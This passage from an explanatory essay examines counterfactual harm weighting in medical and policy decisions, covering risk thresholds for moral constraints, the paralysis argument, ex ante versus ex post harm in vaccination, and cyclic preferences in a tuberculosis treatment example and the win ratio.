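| What the doctor counts as a fact | Gains | Losses | Score at *w* = 2 | Score at *w* = 3 |
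|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every patient has the same chance | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The type of headache | 15 | 7 | 1 | −6 |
| Each patient's response to each treatment | 29 | 21 | −13 | −34 |

In the middle row, migraine patients gain 15 expected recoveries (30 × 50%), and the others lose 7 (70 × 10%). The last row assumes that every patient's response to each treatment is fixed, and that the responses to the two treatments are independent within each headache type. Of the 70 patients with other headaches, 21 would then find relief only on the old treatment and 14 only on the new one.

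 The 14 and the 21 are different people, and the 14 together with 15 migraine patients make up the 29 gains.

The average improvement is eight patients in every row. Each additional fact separates people who gain from people who lose. This raises gains and losses by the same amount, but only the losses carry extra weight. So the more a doctor treats as fact rather than chance, the harder it is for a new treatment to pass the weighted rule, and the further that rule moves from an ordinary comparison of recovery rates.

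Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that "first do no harm" depends on what people count as harm, which depends on which parts of a problem they think could be controlled. Nobody controls a fair spin, but a doctor might one day test for migraine or for a gene. They see this dependence as an advantage because a decision-maker has to state openly what counts as chance. Two doctors with the same harm weight, baseline and trial results can therefore disagree about whether a treatment is harmful.

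### Whether anyone can tell fact from chance

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether there is a fact about how a patient would have fared under the other option. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes a 25-year debate on this between the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid. Pearl treats the probabilities in a causal model as a measure of ignorance. In his view, someone who knew every relevant detail of a patient's body and history could work out the result of each treatment. Dawid replies that science does not justify this assumption, and that it is meaningless to ask what would have happened when no real hidden factor determines the result.

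Beckers proposes a compromise in which some outcomes are truly a matter of chance, but what would have happened under the other option still has a probability. If a model already includes every real cause, the result under one option is independent of the result under the other. Suppose a player dies using the seven-chamber gun. The probability that he would have survived with the six-chamber gun is then 5/6, as it is for any other player. Since the seven-chamber gun kills 1/7 of players, the probability that a player dies with it but would have survived with the six-chamber gun is 1/7 × 5/6, or 5/42.

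That is the share Gelman and Mikhaeil used to get −1/21. On Beckers's account, real chance does not remove the killed group, and a player could still give those deaths extra weight. To reach +1/84, the player must also decide that such deaths shouldn't count separately. Dawid's view gives a reason for this, because it makes no sense to count people by a result that was never settled, but Beckers's view leaves the question open.

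In medicine, it is seldom obvious which outcomes are due to chance. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, use the example of a trial of a new school curriculum. Test scores can vary because students differ, the same trial would go differently on another occasion, a student's performance is partly random, or the test measures it badly. Researchers cannot fully separate these sources, and often have to assume that one is present or absent. The assumption can matter a great deal. Bynum and colleagues find that an effect can be positive under one definition and negative under another, even for the same person in the same trial.

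A doctor who treats the same patient for twenty headaches can see whether the drug works every time, never, or about half the time, which can help show whether the patient's result is fixed or a matter of chance. Nobody can repeat a treatment on a patient who has died, so this distinction is hardest to draw for the gravest harms. Bynum and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to report estimates for several plausible definitions. A hospital could do the same with the weighted rule by calculating the score twice, treating patients' results first as facts and then as chances. If both scores have the same sign, the hospital doesn't need to decide which treatment of the results is right.

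### The judge and the cost of bail

The bail example from Koch and colleagues replaces the six-chamber gun in the roulette example with release, the seven-chamber gun with cash bail, and death with rearrest. The verdict is the same, but preferring release no longer seems absurd. In *The Application Matters*, Mikhaeil accepts that this limits how much an argument from intuition can prove. The roulette verdict may show only that people don't hold this utility when they play roulette.

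The bail example is weakened by the fact that a judge can prefer release without a counterfactual utility. A standard utility that subtracts a fixed amount *c* whenever the judge imposes bail gives the same result, and Koch and colleagues themselves mention a utility of this form.

Bail raises the share of people who avoid rearrest by 1/42. The judge therefore prefers release whenever *c* is above 1/42, meaning that imposing bail on 42 people seems worse than allowing one more rearrest. A judge who cares about liberty could easily hold that view without asking what would have happened to anyone under the other decision.

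Suppose researchers found that bail never leads to a rearrest that release would have avoided, while the overall rearrest rates under bail and release stayed the same. Bail would then prevent one rearrest in every 42 cases. A judge who applied the weighted rule would switch to imposing bail, while one who objected to detention itself would keep releasing people, so the choice would show which utility the judge has. Koch and colleagues defend release by pointing to "the harms of coercive state intervention", which sounds more like an objection to detention itself.

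Independence is also less plausible for people than for guns. Someone with a long record and no job may be likely to reoffend with or without bail. If the same people tend to be rearrested under both decisions, bail causes an additional rearrest in fewer than 5 in 42 cases. At a weight of 2, the rule favors bail once that share is below 1 in 42.

### Turning a score for outcomes into a score for chances

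Koch and colleagues also object that Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal is ambiguous. The original utility gives scores only for life and death, coded as 1 and 0. If outcomes are averaged before they are scored, the utility must also cover the values in between, such as a survival chance of 5/6, and many formulas agree at 0 and 1 but disagree elsewhere. In the formulas below, *a* is the result with the old option and *b* is the result with the new one. Each formula gives +0.5 for a person saved, −1 for a person killed and 0 for everyone else.

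| Formula for the score of switching | Score with *a* = 5/6 and *b* = 6/7 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 if *b* is larger, −1 if *a* is larger, 0 if they are equal | 0.5 | Seven chambers |
| 0.5 × (*b* − *a*) if *b* is larger, *b* − *a* otherwise | 1/84 | Seven chambers |
| 0.5 × (1 − *a*)*b* − *a*(1 − *b*) | −1/21 | Six chambers |

Koch and colleagues attribute the top formula to Gelman and Mikhaeil and contrast it with the bottom one, but Gelman and Mikhaeil print the middle formula.

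The ambiguity is real, but the three formulas are not equally good. The top one ignores how much each patient's chance changes. Imagine a drug that raises the survival chance of 90 patients by one percentage point and lowers that of 10 patients by 20 points. On balance, about one more patient is expected to die. The drug still passes under the top formula, which counts 90 gains against 10 losses. The middle formula sets 0.9 expected lives gained against 2 lost, so the drug fails at any weight of 1 or more. The bottom formula gives the same score as weighting first with independent outcomes, as Koch and colleagues point out. Choosing between the middle and bottom formulas is therefore the original choice between averaging first and weighting first. Koch and colleagues are right that the utility for life and death does not settle that choice.

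### One treatment for people with different risks

They next object that averaging first removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve. If everyone has the same chance of survival on each option, switching either raises or lowers that chance. The harm weight changes the size of the score but never its sign, so the player always chooses the gun with the better odds, just as he would with a standard utility. Koch and colleagues prove more generally that, for two options and under mild conditions, any utility that depends on the two average outcomes leads to the same choices as some utility that scores each option by its own average alone.

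This criticism of the solution to the roulette example is fair, but the proof uses a single pair of averages for the whole population. In the headache case, Gelman and Mikhaeil instead average within each type of patient and then apply the weight across types. Suppose a hospital can stock only one of two drugs, and half its patients carry a certain gene. In each of the following situations, 60 of 100 patients survive on the old drug and 70 on the new one.

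| Situation | Survival of carriers, old to new | Survival of others, old to new | Gains | Losses | Score at *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gene makes no difference | 60% to 70% | 60% to 70% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The new drug suits carriers | 40% to 90% | 80% to 50% | 25 | 15 | −5 |
| The new drug suits the others | 80% to 50% | 40% to 90% | 25 | 15 | −5 |

The hospital adopts the new drug if the gene makes no difference and rejects it otherwise, although the overall survival rates never change. No standard utility can reproduce these choices, because its expected value changes linearly with each group's chance of survival. When the gene makes no difference, each group's chances are halfway between its chances in the other two situations, so the expected value is halfway too. A standard utility that rejects the drug in both of those situations must therefore also reject it when the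 gene makes no difference. This holds even if the hospital values the two groups differently or adds a penalty for switching. The asymmetry therefore remains even when people with different risks must all get the same treatment.

Koch and colleagues show that averaging first can violate the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two prospects to persist when each is mixed with the same third prospect. Their example compares a population in which the new option saves everyone with one in which it kills everyone. In their version of the utility, choosing the new option scores 0.5 in the first population and 0 in the second. They then mix each population with more people whom the new option kills, so that it kills 60% of the first population and still kills everyone in the second. Both now score 0, so the first is no longer preferred.

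That example depends on how Koch and colleagues divide the score between the two options. Gelman and Mikhaeil print a formula that scores the new option relative to the old one. Under that formula, the mixed population scores −0.2 and the other −1, so the preference does not change. When everyone faces the same risk, the formula ranks populations in the same order as the average effect, which satisfies the axiom.

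The violation returns when risks differ. Suppose the hospital knows that the new drug helps either carriers or non-carriers and harms the other group, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Averaged over both, every patient's chance of survival rises from 60% to 70%. The score is 10, so the hospital adopts the drug. The next day a laboratory reports which half of the patients the drug harms. Whichever half it is, the score falls to −5 and the hospital has to go back to the old drug, as it could have predicted before the report arrived.

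Koch and colleagues prove that a utility avoids such violations if it adds up separate scores for each option's outcome. With only two options, however, that kind of utility leads to the same choices as a standard one. A hospital that weights first also avoids the reversal, because its score before the report is the average of the scores it could have afterwards, but by the same reasoning it would have to keep the six-chamber gun.

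## Applying the rule when every act carries some risk

The strict rule forbids any treatment that leaves someone worse off, but physicians seldom know in advance whether a treatment will do that. A new drug may have killed none of the first 5,000 patients and still have a small chance of killing the next one. Anyone who adopts the rule therefore has to decide how likely a harm must be before it forbids a treatment.

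### How much risk is too much

The philosopher Michael Huemer points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that a rule against any chance of harm would forbid almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which might kill a pedestrian. A physician who measures harm relative to the current drug could always obey such a rule by keeping that drug, but could never change a treatment. Nozick's side constraints don't leave even that option, because carrying on as before might also kill somebody.

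A rule that applied only when harm was certain would forbid almost nothing, because harm is almost never certain. It would allow a physician to give a patient a drug with a 99% chance of killing him, provided that doing so helped enough other people.

The usual compromise is a threshold. If the threshold is 5%, a physician may not take a greater risk of harming someone, whatever the benefits, but may weigh smaller risks against benefits. It is hard to say why the threshold should be 5% and not 4% or 6%, but that alone may not be a serious objection, since speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too.

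Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a worse problem. Two skiers are heading down different parts of a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. He believes that he may kill a skier who means to cause the avalanche, but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has a 3% chance of being unaware, independently of the other. With a limit of 5%, the marksman may shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one of them is unaware is

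1 − 0.97² = 0.0591

or 5.91%, so he may not shoot both.

He might reply that each shot is a separate act with its own 3% risk. But if the skiers lined up, he could kill both with one bullet, and that single act would carry a risk of 5.91%. It is hard to believe that he may shoot them with two bullets but not with one.

Small risks also accumulate. If each operation has a 0.1% chance of wrongly killing a patient, a surgeon's total risk passes 5% at the 52nd operation. Huemer objects more generally that a threshold violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is right whether or not the person does the other, then doing both should be right.

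### Replies from defenders of constraints

A defender could apply the limit to a whole series of acts, so that shooting one skier uses up most of the total risk the marksman may take. Huemer tests this using the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, which is 1 in 20,000 if the limit is 5%. If the chance were just below that in each case, a country that convicted a million people would still punish about 50 innocent people. A limit on the whole series would therefore require almost any large country to close its courts.

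Giving each jury its own allowance doesn't help much. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%. The verdict would then depend on what the jurors had decided in earlier trials.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) suggests a limit on the risk to each potential victim instead. Each skier faces a 3% risk of wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. This fits with the separateness of persons, since nobody bears the combined risk of 5.91%.

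Huemer replies that the original problem returns when two acts endanger the same person. He also describes a soldier who could end a war, and save many more lives than he took, by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Alternatively, the soldier could let a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% per person, he may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%. A defender could add a limit on the expected number of victims, but then risks to different people would add up again, as they did for the skiers.

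Another approach replaces the limit with a ceiling on the value of good results. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives is never worth more than 100 units, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Saving lives can then never justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%. This creates a problem if the ceiling applies to the combined value of everything a person does. Someone whose rescues already add up to 95 units could save another million people and gain at most 5 more. That would not justify even a 1% risk of killing someone, which has a value of −10.

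Huemer prefers to give each constraint a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of breaking the constraint. This applies the weighted rule to risk. At a harm weight of 100, a 3% risk of killing an unaware skier counts as much as three missed rescues, and the shot saves ten people. Two shots count as six missed rescues against 20 people saved. If either shot is right on its own, taking both is also right, because there is no risk limit for the second one to cross. To accept this, a defender of the strict rule must admit that enough good could outweigh a death.

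### The paralysis argument

A finite weight does not solve every problem. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that anyone who gives harm extra weight should try to do as little as possible. They don't recommend this. They think that the conclusion is absurd and that something in the usual view of harm must therefore change. Their argument has six premises:

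1. Almost everything people do affects who will later exist. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can decide which sperm fertilizes the egg.
2. The people who exist as a result will cause some deaths and prevent others, in road accidents for example, and so will their descendants. Over time, both totals become very large.
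3. Nobody can predict these effects, so the driver has no more reason to expect extra deaths than to expect extra rescues.
4. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
5. The reasons for providing a benefit are not much stronger, if at all, than the reasons for allowing one.
6. The unpredictable effects matter far more in total than the predictable ones, such as having milk for breakfast.

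The driver should therefore stay at home, where she merely allows whatever happens, and the same reasoning applies to nearly everything else she might do. MacAskill and Mogensen compare her to someone who can win $1 by rolling a pair of enchanted dice that will either save a life or kill someone. Most people who believe in constraints would say she should not roll them.

Without the premise that providing a benefit matters no more than allowing one, extra weight on rescues could cancel the extra weight on deaths, as in the drug example. MacAskill and Mogensen defend the premise with a case in which someone has the only vial of a medicine. She can use it to save one person or leave it for somebody else who will save five. Clearly she should leave it, which suggests that a rescue isn't worth more just because she performs it herself.

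Suppose a drive to buy a carton of milk will eventually prevent 1,000 deaths and cause 1,000 others. Under the weighted rule, a harm weight of 2 gives the drive a score of 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. Even a weight of 1.01 gives −10, and the benefit of the milk is too small to offset that. The problem therefore affects every weight above 1, not just very large ones.

However, this calculation uses staying at home as the baseline. If someone's baseline is her usual Saturday drive, staying at home scores −1,000 and she has to keep driving, much as each of the two hospitals had to keep its current drug. MacAskill and Mogensen can conclude that people should do nothing only if they distinguish doing harm from allowing it.

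### Ways to avoid paralysis

The philosopher James Lenman thinks people can ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no fixed level of probability could separate the foreseeable from the unforeseeable. Suppose someone may ignore a risk of killing one person when its probability is just below that level. If she learns that the button she is about to press has the same probability of killing a million people, she plainly ought to reconsider.

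Other replies rely on the long chain of events between the drive and the deaths. Most of these deaths happen through other people's voluntary acts, so perhaps the driver doesn't do harm in those cases. But an arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator also does harm through someone else's acts, and the sale seems wrong even if a competitor would otherwise make it. The complexity of the chain doesn't seem to matter either. A volunteer at a magic show who presses a button on a machine, knowing that it will kill a man in the front row, has killed him even if nobody understands how the machine works.

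The driver could also question whether staying at home is harmless. If an earthquake throws a woman on top of someone who will suffocate unless she moves, her lying still seems like killing. If keeping still can sometimes do harm, staying at home may be no better than driving. MacAskill and Mogensen regard the earthquake case as unusual, though they are not completely confident that their argument favors sitting still. They suspect that if it doesn't, it will require something almost as bad, such as never making plans.

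The non-identity problem resolves only part of the difficulty. The drive does not leave people worse off if they owe their existence to it, but those people will cause accidents that kill others who would have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by the drive owes their existence to it.

A more promising reply is that the drive raises nobody's risk of death, because as far as anyone can tell, it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores the idea that the constraint against doing harm works differently for such behavior. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly distinguishes between kinds of causation. It argues that a couple's marriage causes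 their child's existence in the sense that matters for responsibility, but the mother's old schoolteacher does not.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject the appeal to risk because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance with an automatic system that prevents it from stopping for a pedestrian if a greater number of patients on board would die because it stopped. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would still be wrong.

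But unlike the drive to buy milk, the ambulance trip reaches a point when a particular pedestrian is standing in the road, her risk of death has jumped, and the ambulance keeps going. The drive may never reach such a point, because nobody, including the driver, can trace a distant death back to it. Someone could therefore object to the ambulance and still think that the drive is permissible.

MacAskill and Mogensen propose acting for the sake of the very long-term future, for example by working to prevent a catastrophic pandemic, because the expected benefits are then large enough to compete with the unpredictable harms. But this solution permits only acts that serve future generations, so people would have to devote nearly all of their lives to them. Most people who believe in constraints want a less demanding morality.

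### Whether a safer choice can harm someone

The reply based on risk raises a question that also comes up in ordinary medicine. Suppose a disease would kill 100 of a country's million people. A vaccine would prevent all 100 deaths but kill 10 other people through an allergy no test can detect. The government must vaccinate everyone or no one. Vaccination lowers each person's risk of death from 100 in a million to 10 in a million. Maria receives the vaccine and dies of the allergy.

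On the counterfactual account, the vaccine harmed Maria because she would have lived without it. But the choice to vaccinate her made her death less likely, and a doctor who cared only about her would have advised it. If we judge harm *ex post*, by how people end up, the strict rule forbids the vaccine, and the weighted rule permits it only if *w* is below 10. If we judge harm *ex ante*, by each person's prospects, even the strict rule permits the vaccine.

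### The case for judging by prospects

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues for doing what is best in expectation for everybody. It is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and many dealings with individuals can add up to dealing with a group. Suppose a nurse vaccinates the million people one at a time. The nurse compares a risk of 100 in a million with one of 10 in a million and gives Maria the injection. The same reasoning applies to each of the other patients, and if every injection is right, it is hard to see how the whole program could be wrong.

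Johann Frick made a similar argument in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). As a contractualist, he thinks an act is permissible only if it is justifiable to each person it affects. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise full health. If a parent could reasonably choose the riskier vaccine for one child, Frick argues, officials may choose it for all of them, although about 1,000 will die. He would not let officials choose a vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names they knew, because they could not justify that choice to those children.

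This argument works only if a policy divides into separate gambles. Frick assumes that his vaccines involve individual gambles with equal risks, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* denies that the routine risks of social life divide this way. A factory's smoke, for example, may be much more dangerous to people with asthma than to everyone else.

Judging by prospects also makes sense of screening healthy people for disease. Some of them will have treatment for a condition that would never have troubled them. *"First, do no harm"? Non-maleficence, population health and the ethics of risk* proposes an "ex-ante Do No Harm" principle to explain how screening can be permissible even though it leaves some people worse off.

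### The case for judging by outcomes

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) defends the *ex post* view with the case of two children, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can give both children one of two medicines. The safe one would leave each with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The risky one would leave one child with perfect sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight.

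The risky medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, so it gives both children better prospects than the safe one does. But Teresa cares about inequality. If she knew which child would be the lucky one, she would choose the safe medicine for the other's sake. So she already knows that she would choose the safe medicine if she had all the facts. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that rationality requires her to choose it now, a requirement they call the Principle of Full Information. The hospital broke this principle when it adopted a drug just before a laboratory report that was bound to make it reverse its decision.

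They also argue that ignorance is a poor excuse. If Teresa could easily find out which child would lose, she should, and she could not justify the risky medicine to Bill by saying she hadn't checked. But a government that judges only by prospects may have a reason to avoid learning who is allergic to its vaccine. If it learned the ten names and still had to vaccinate everyone or no one, it could no longer say the vaccine was in everyone's interest.

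Hare's argument is still a problem for them. They accept that Teresa could reasonably give the risky medicine to Adam if he were the only child, and likewise to Bill, so they have to explain why she may not give it to both. Their best answer is that inequality exists only when there are two children to compare. That answer is convincing for someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, but it gives nobody else a reason to reject the risky medicine.

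It also gives little reason to reject the vaccine. Death is the worst outcome in that case, and vaccination reduces the number of people who suffer it from 100 to 10, so a concern for the worst off favors vaccinating. With full information, the government would know the names of the 10 people the vaccine would kill and the 100 it would save. If it would still vaccinate, then under the Principle of Full Information it should vaccinate now. Only someone who would refuse to kill 10 known people to save 100 others has to reject the vaccine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve set aside cases that involve imposing harm, so they do not say whether that refusal would be right.

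The two views conflict more sharply when the benefits are small. Suppose a vaccine spares each of the million people a week of mild illness but kills ten of them. Many people might accept that risk, just as they accept the added risk of cycling to a shop instead of walking to save half an hour. Judged by outcomes, though, ten people die so that others can avoid a week in bed, which is hard to justify to the ten. But the same reasoning would forbid driving on residential streets, which also brings most people modest benefits and kills a few.

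Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their view to breast cancer screening. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected drawbacks for each woman slightly outweighed the benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that doctors should not advise a patient to have a test that is bad for her in expectation. But they suggest that officials might take money from services that give every woman a modest benefit and use it to make screening more accurate. Every woman's prospects would be slightly worse than with no screening program, but fewer women would die early.

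### Different descriptions of the same people

Anyone who judges by prospects must be able to say what each person's prospects are. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that the answer can depend on how one describes the person. Her later paper *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of language. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe that one is visible tonight and the other isn't. Similarly, an official who doesn't know that two descriptions fit the same person can assign that person a different risk under each, without making a mistake.

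Suppose Ann and Ben are the only patients in a hospital, and exactly one of them carries a certain gene. Nobody knows which, and each is equally likely to be the carrier. On the old drug, both have a 60% chance of survival. On the new drug, the carrier has a 50% chance and the other patient has a 90% chance.

| Description of the patient | Survival on the old drug | Survival on the new drug |
|---|---|---|
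| Ann | 60% | 70% |
| Ben | 60% | 70% |
| The carrier | 60% | 50% |
| The non-carrier | 60% | 90% |

If the physician identifies her two patients by name, both have better prospects on the new drug, since the average of 50% and 90% is 70%. If she identifies them by gene, one patient's prospects get worse. The strict rule, applied to prospects, therefore allows her to switch drugs when she thinks of her patients by name but not when she thinks of them by gene, even though the patients, the drugs and the evidence are the same.

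One response is to use whatever description people would use for themselves. Ann thinks of herself as "I", not as "the carrier", and she would want the new drug. Mahtani prefers to rewrite the principle to refer explicitly to all possible descriptions. In *Names that contain multitudes*, an article for a general audience, she more modestly advises policymakers to consider how they are describing people and whether another description would change their decision.

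Requiring better prospects under every description would be very restrictive. Whoever fits the description "the first person the vaccine will kill" does not have better prospects with the vaccine. If descriptions like that count, the strict rule forbids everything *ex ante* that it forbids *ex post*, so judging by prospects makes it no less restrictive. A sensible restriction would be to count only descriptions that doctors could use to treat people differently. A hidden allergy would not count until there was a test for it.

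The government would have to take age into account. Suppose that all ten people the vaccine kills are among the country's 20,000 residents over 80, and that the disease would have killed eight people in that group. The average risk of death across the population still falls from 100 in a million to 10 in a million, but for people over 80 it rises from 400 in a million to 500 in a million. A government that knows everyone's age cannot truthfully tell people over 80 that the vaccine improves their chances of survival. If it can exempt them, eight of them will die of the disease instead of ten from the vaccine.

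## Whether the rule gives consistent choices

Under the weighted rule, two hospitals with the same evidence can keep different drugs, because each measures harm relative to the drug it already uses. Some statisticians suspect a deeper fault, that anyone who follows the rule will eventually make contradictory choices. The usual test of consistency is a set of four axioms about preferences from the 1940s work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

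### The axioms and the money pump

The axioms concern prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, a physician either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she prefers drug A to drug B and drug B to drug C, she also prefers A to C. Independence, which averaging first can violate, requires that her preference between two prospects stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A with some small risk of C to the certainty of B. This means no outcome can be so bad that she would reject even the smallest chance of it.

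Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. This means that each outcome can be given a score such that the person always chooses an option with the highest probability-weighted average score, even if they never calculate anything.

Someone whose preferences violate transitivity can lose money through a series of trades that economists call a money pump. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. A trader offers to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A, charging a dollar each time. The person accepts each offer and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer.

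Gelman and Mikhaeil warn that any utility that depends on unrealized outcomes can give incoherent recommendations, and that an incoherent rule should allow either a money pump or some other absurd result. They illustrate this with two lotteries that each give a 60% chance of $100. The first is a single draw. The second pays $100 half the time and otherwise gives the player a ticket with a 20% chance of $100. Someone who marks down every uncertain prospect by 10% values the first lottery at 0.54 of a sure $100 and the second at 0.531, because the markdown applies twice to the ticket.

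The weighted rule does not have this fault. Its score depends on how many people each option would save or kill, which the number of stages in a lottery does not change. The rule is more like regret theory, which Gelman and Mikhaeil cite as the source of their warning.

### Regret

David Bell developed one version of regret theory in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982). Bell suggested that expected utility seems to fail as an account of people's choices because money alone does not describe what happens to them. Someone who wins nothing may also learn that another choice would have paid well. Koch and colleagues write Bell's score for a choice that pays *x*, when the other option would have paid *y*, as

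score = *x* + *f*(*x* − *y*), with *f*(*r*) = 1 − e<sup>−λ*r*</sup>

When *x* is larger than *y*, the person rejoices and *f* adds at most one point. When *x* is smaller, the person feels regret and *f* subtracts an amount that grows very quickly as the gap between them widens. The positive number λ controls how quickly this amount grows.

Regret can explain the Allais paradox. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Mixing a 75% chance of nothing into each option in the first pair produces the second pair, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first pair to prefer it in the second.

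Suppose the lotteries are independent. In both experiments, someone who tries for $4,000 has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000. The risk of choosing the other option differs between the experiments. Someone who takes the certain $3,000 can miss at most an extra $1,000, but someone who takes the 25% chance of $3,000 has a 15% chance of getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid $4,000. With λ at 0.003, missing $4,000 hurts about 20 times as much as missing $3,000, and Bell's formula gives the choices that most people made.

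Regret and the harm weight both make losses count for more than gains, and both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But regret needs no baseline, because a person can regret either choice. Loomes and Sugden acknowledge in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* that regret can also lead to cycles. It was an open question whether a rule about harm could lead to them too.

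### Three treatments for tuberculosis

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026) gives a medical example in which it does. The patients have latent tuberculosis (TB), an infection that has not yet become active disease. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death within a year, extensively drug-resistant TB, multidrug-resistant TB, latent TB, a cure with side effects, and a cure without side effects.

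If a hypothetical group of 60 patients goes untreated, 10 die within a year and 50 still have latent TB. Strong antibiotics prevent all the deaths and cure 30 patients, but they cause nausea. The other 30 don't complete the course and develop extensively drug-resistant TB. Weak antibiotics cure 10 patients without side effects and leave 50 with multidrug-resistant TB.

These totals do not show how each patient would do on the other treatments. The following division fits them, and it makes the plausible assumption that healthier patients do at least as well as sicker ones on every treatment. (The paper's appendix misprints the third group's outcome on weak antibiotics, which must be multidrug-resistant TB for the totals to agree.)

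| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Latent TB | Cure with side effects | Cure without side effects |
| 20 | Latent TB | Cure with side effects | Multidrug-resistant TB |
| 20 | Latent TB | Extensively drug-resistant TB | Multidrug-resistant TB |
| 10 | Death | Extensively drug-resistant TB | Multidrug-resistant TB |

Strong antibiotics leave 40 patients better off and 20 worse off than no treatment would. Weak antibiotics also leave 40 better off and 20 worse off than strong antibiotics would. But no treatment leaves 40 better off and 20 worse off than weak antibiotics would.

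A hospital that simply counts gains and losses would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and back to no treatment. A modest harm weight doesn't prevent this. At *w* = 1.5, each switch scores 40 − 1.5 × 20 = 10, so the hospital makes all three. If each switch costs $50,000 in training and discarded stock, the hospital spends $150,000 and ends up back at no treatment.

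Other divisions of the patients also fit the totals. In all of them, strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Leaving patients untreated always beats weak antibiotics, by at least 40 patients to 20. A harm weight above 2 stops the cycle because the rule then doesn't allow an untreated population to switch to either antibiotic.

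### Counting harms without measuring them

Sawant and Stensrud attribute the cycle to counting gains and losses without weighing their size. Strong antibiotics save 10 patients from death, and weak antibiotics spare 10 cured patients some nausea, but each group adds 10 to the count. A patient who goes from latent TB to a drug-resistant form counts as one loss, and so does a patient who loses a cure.

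Each patient in the table does better in two of the three switches and worse in the third, so no individual patient's outcomes form a cycle. The cycle appears only when the hospital combines the patients' outcomes. Majority votes among three candidates can cycle for the same reason.

Medical researchers face a similar problem with the win ratio, a statistic used in several recent trials. They pair every patient on one treatment with every patient on another, then divide the number of pairs in which the first patient did better by the number in which the second did. Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, calculated it for survival times in a trial of 25,371 people with four treatment groups. By this measure, group A outlived group B, B outlived C, C outlived D, and D outlived A. The differences were very small, so chance might explain this case, but Demler and Demler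 prove that such cycles can persist however large the trial. They also prove that the cycles can't occur when the outcome is only whether each patient lived or died.

Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, describe the use of the win ratio in kidney disease, where it combines death, dialysis and the rate at which kidney function declines. A treatment that prolongs life can have the same win ratio as one that slows the decline. They also point out that comparing different patients can give the opposite answer to comparing each patient's own outcomes on the two treatments. Suppose three patients would score 1, 3 and 5 on a new treatment and 6, 2 and 4 on the old one, where higher is better. Two of the three do better on the new treatment, but it wins only three of the nine possible pairings.

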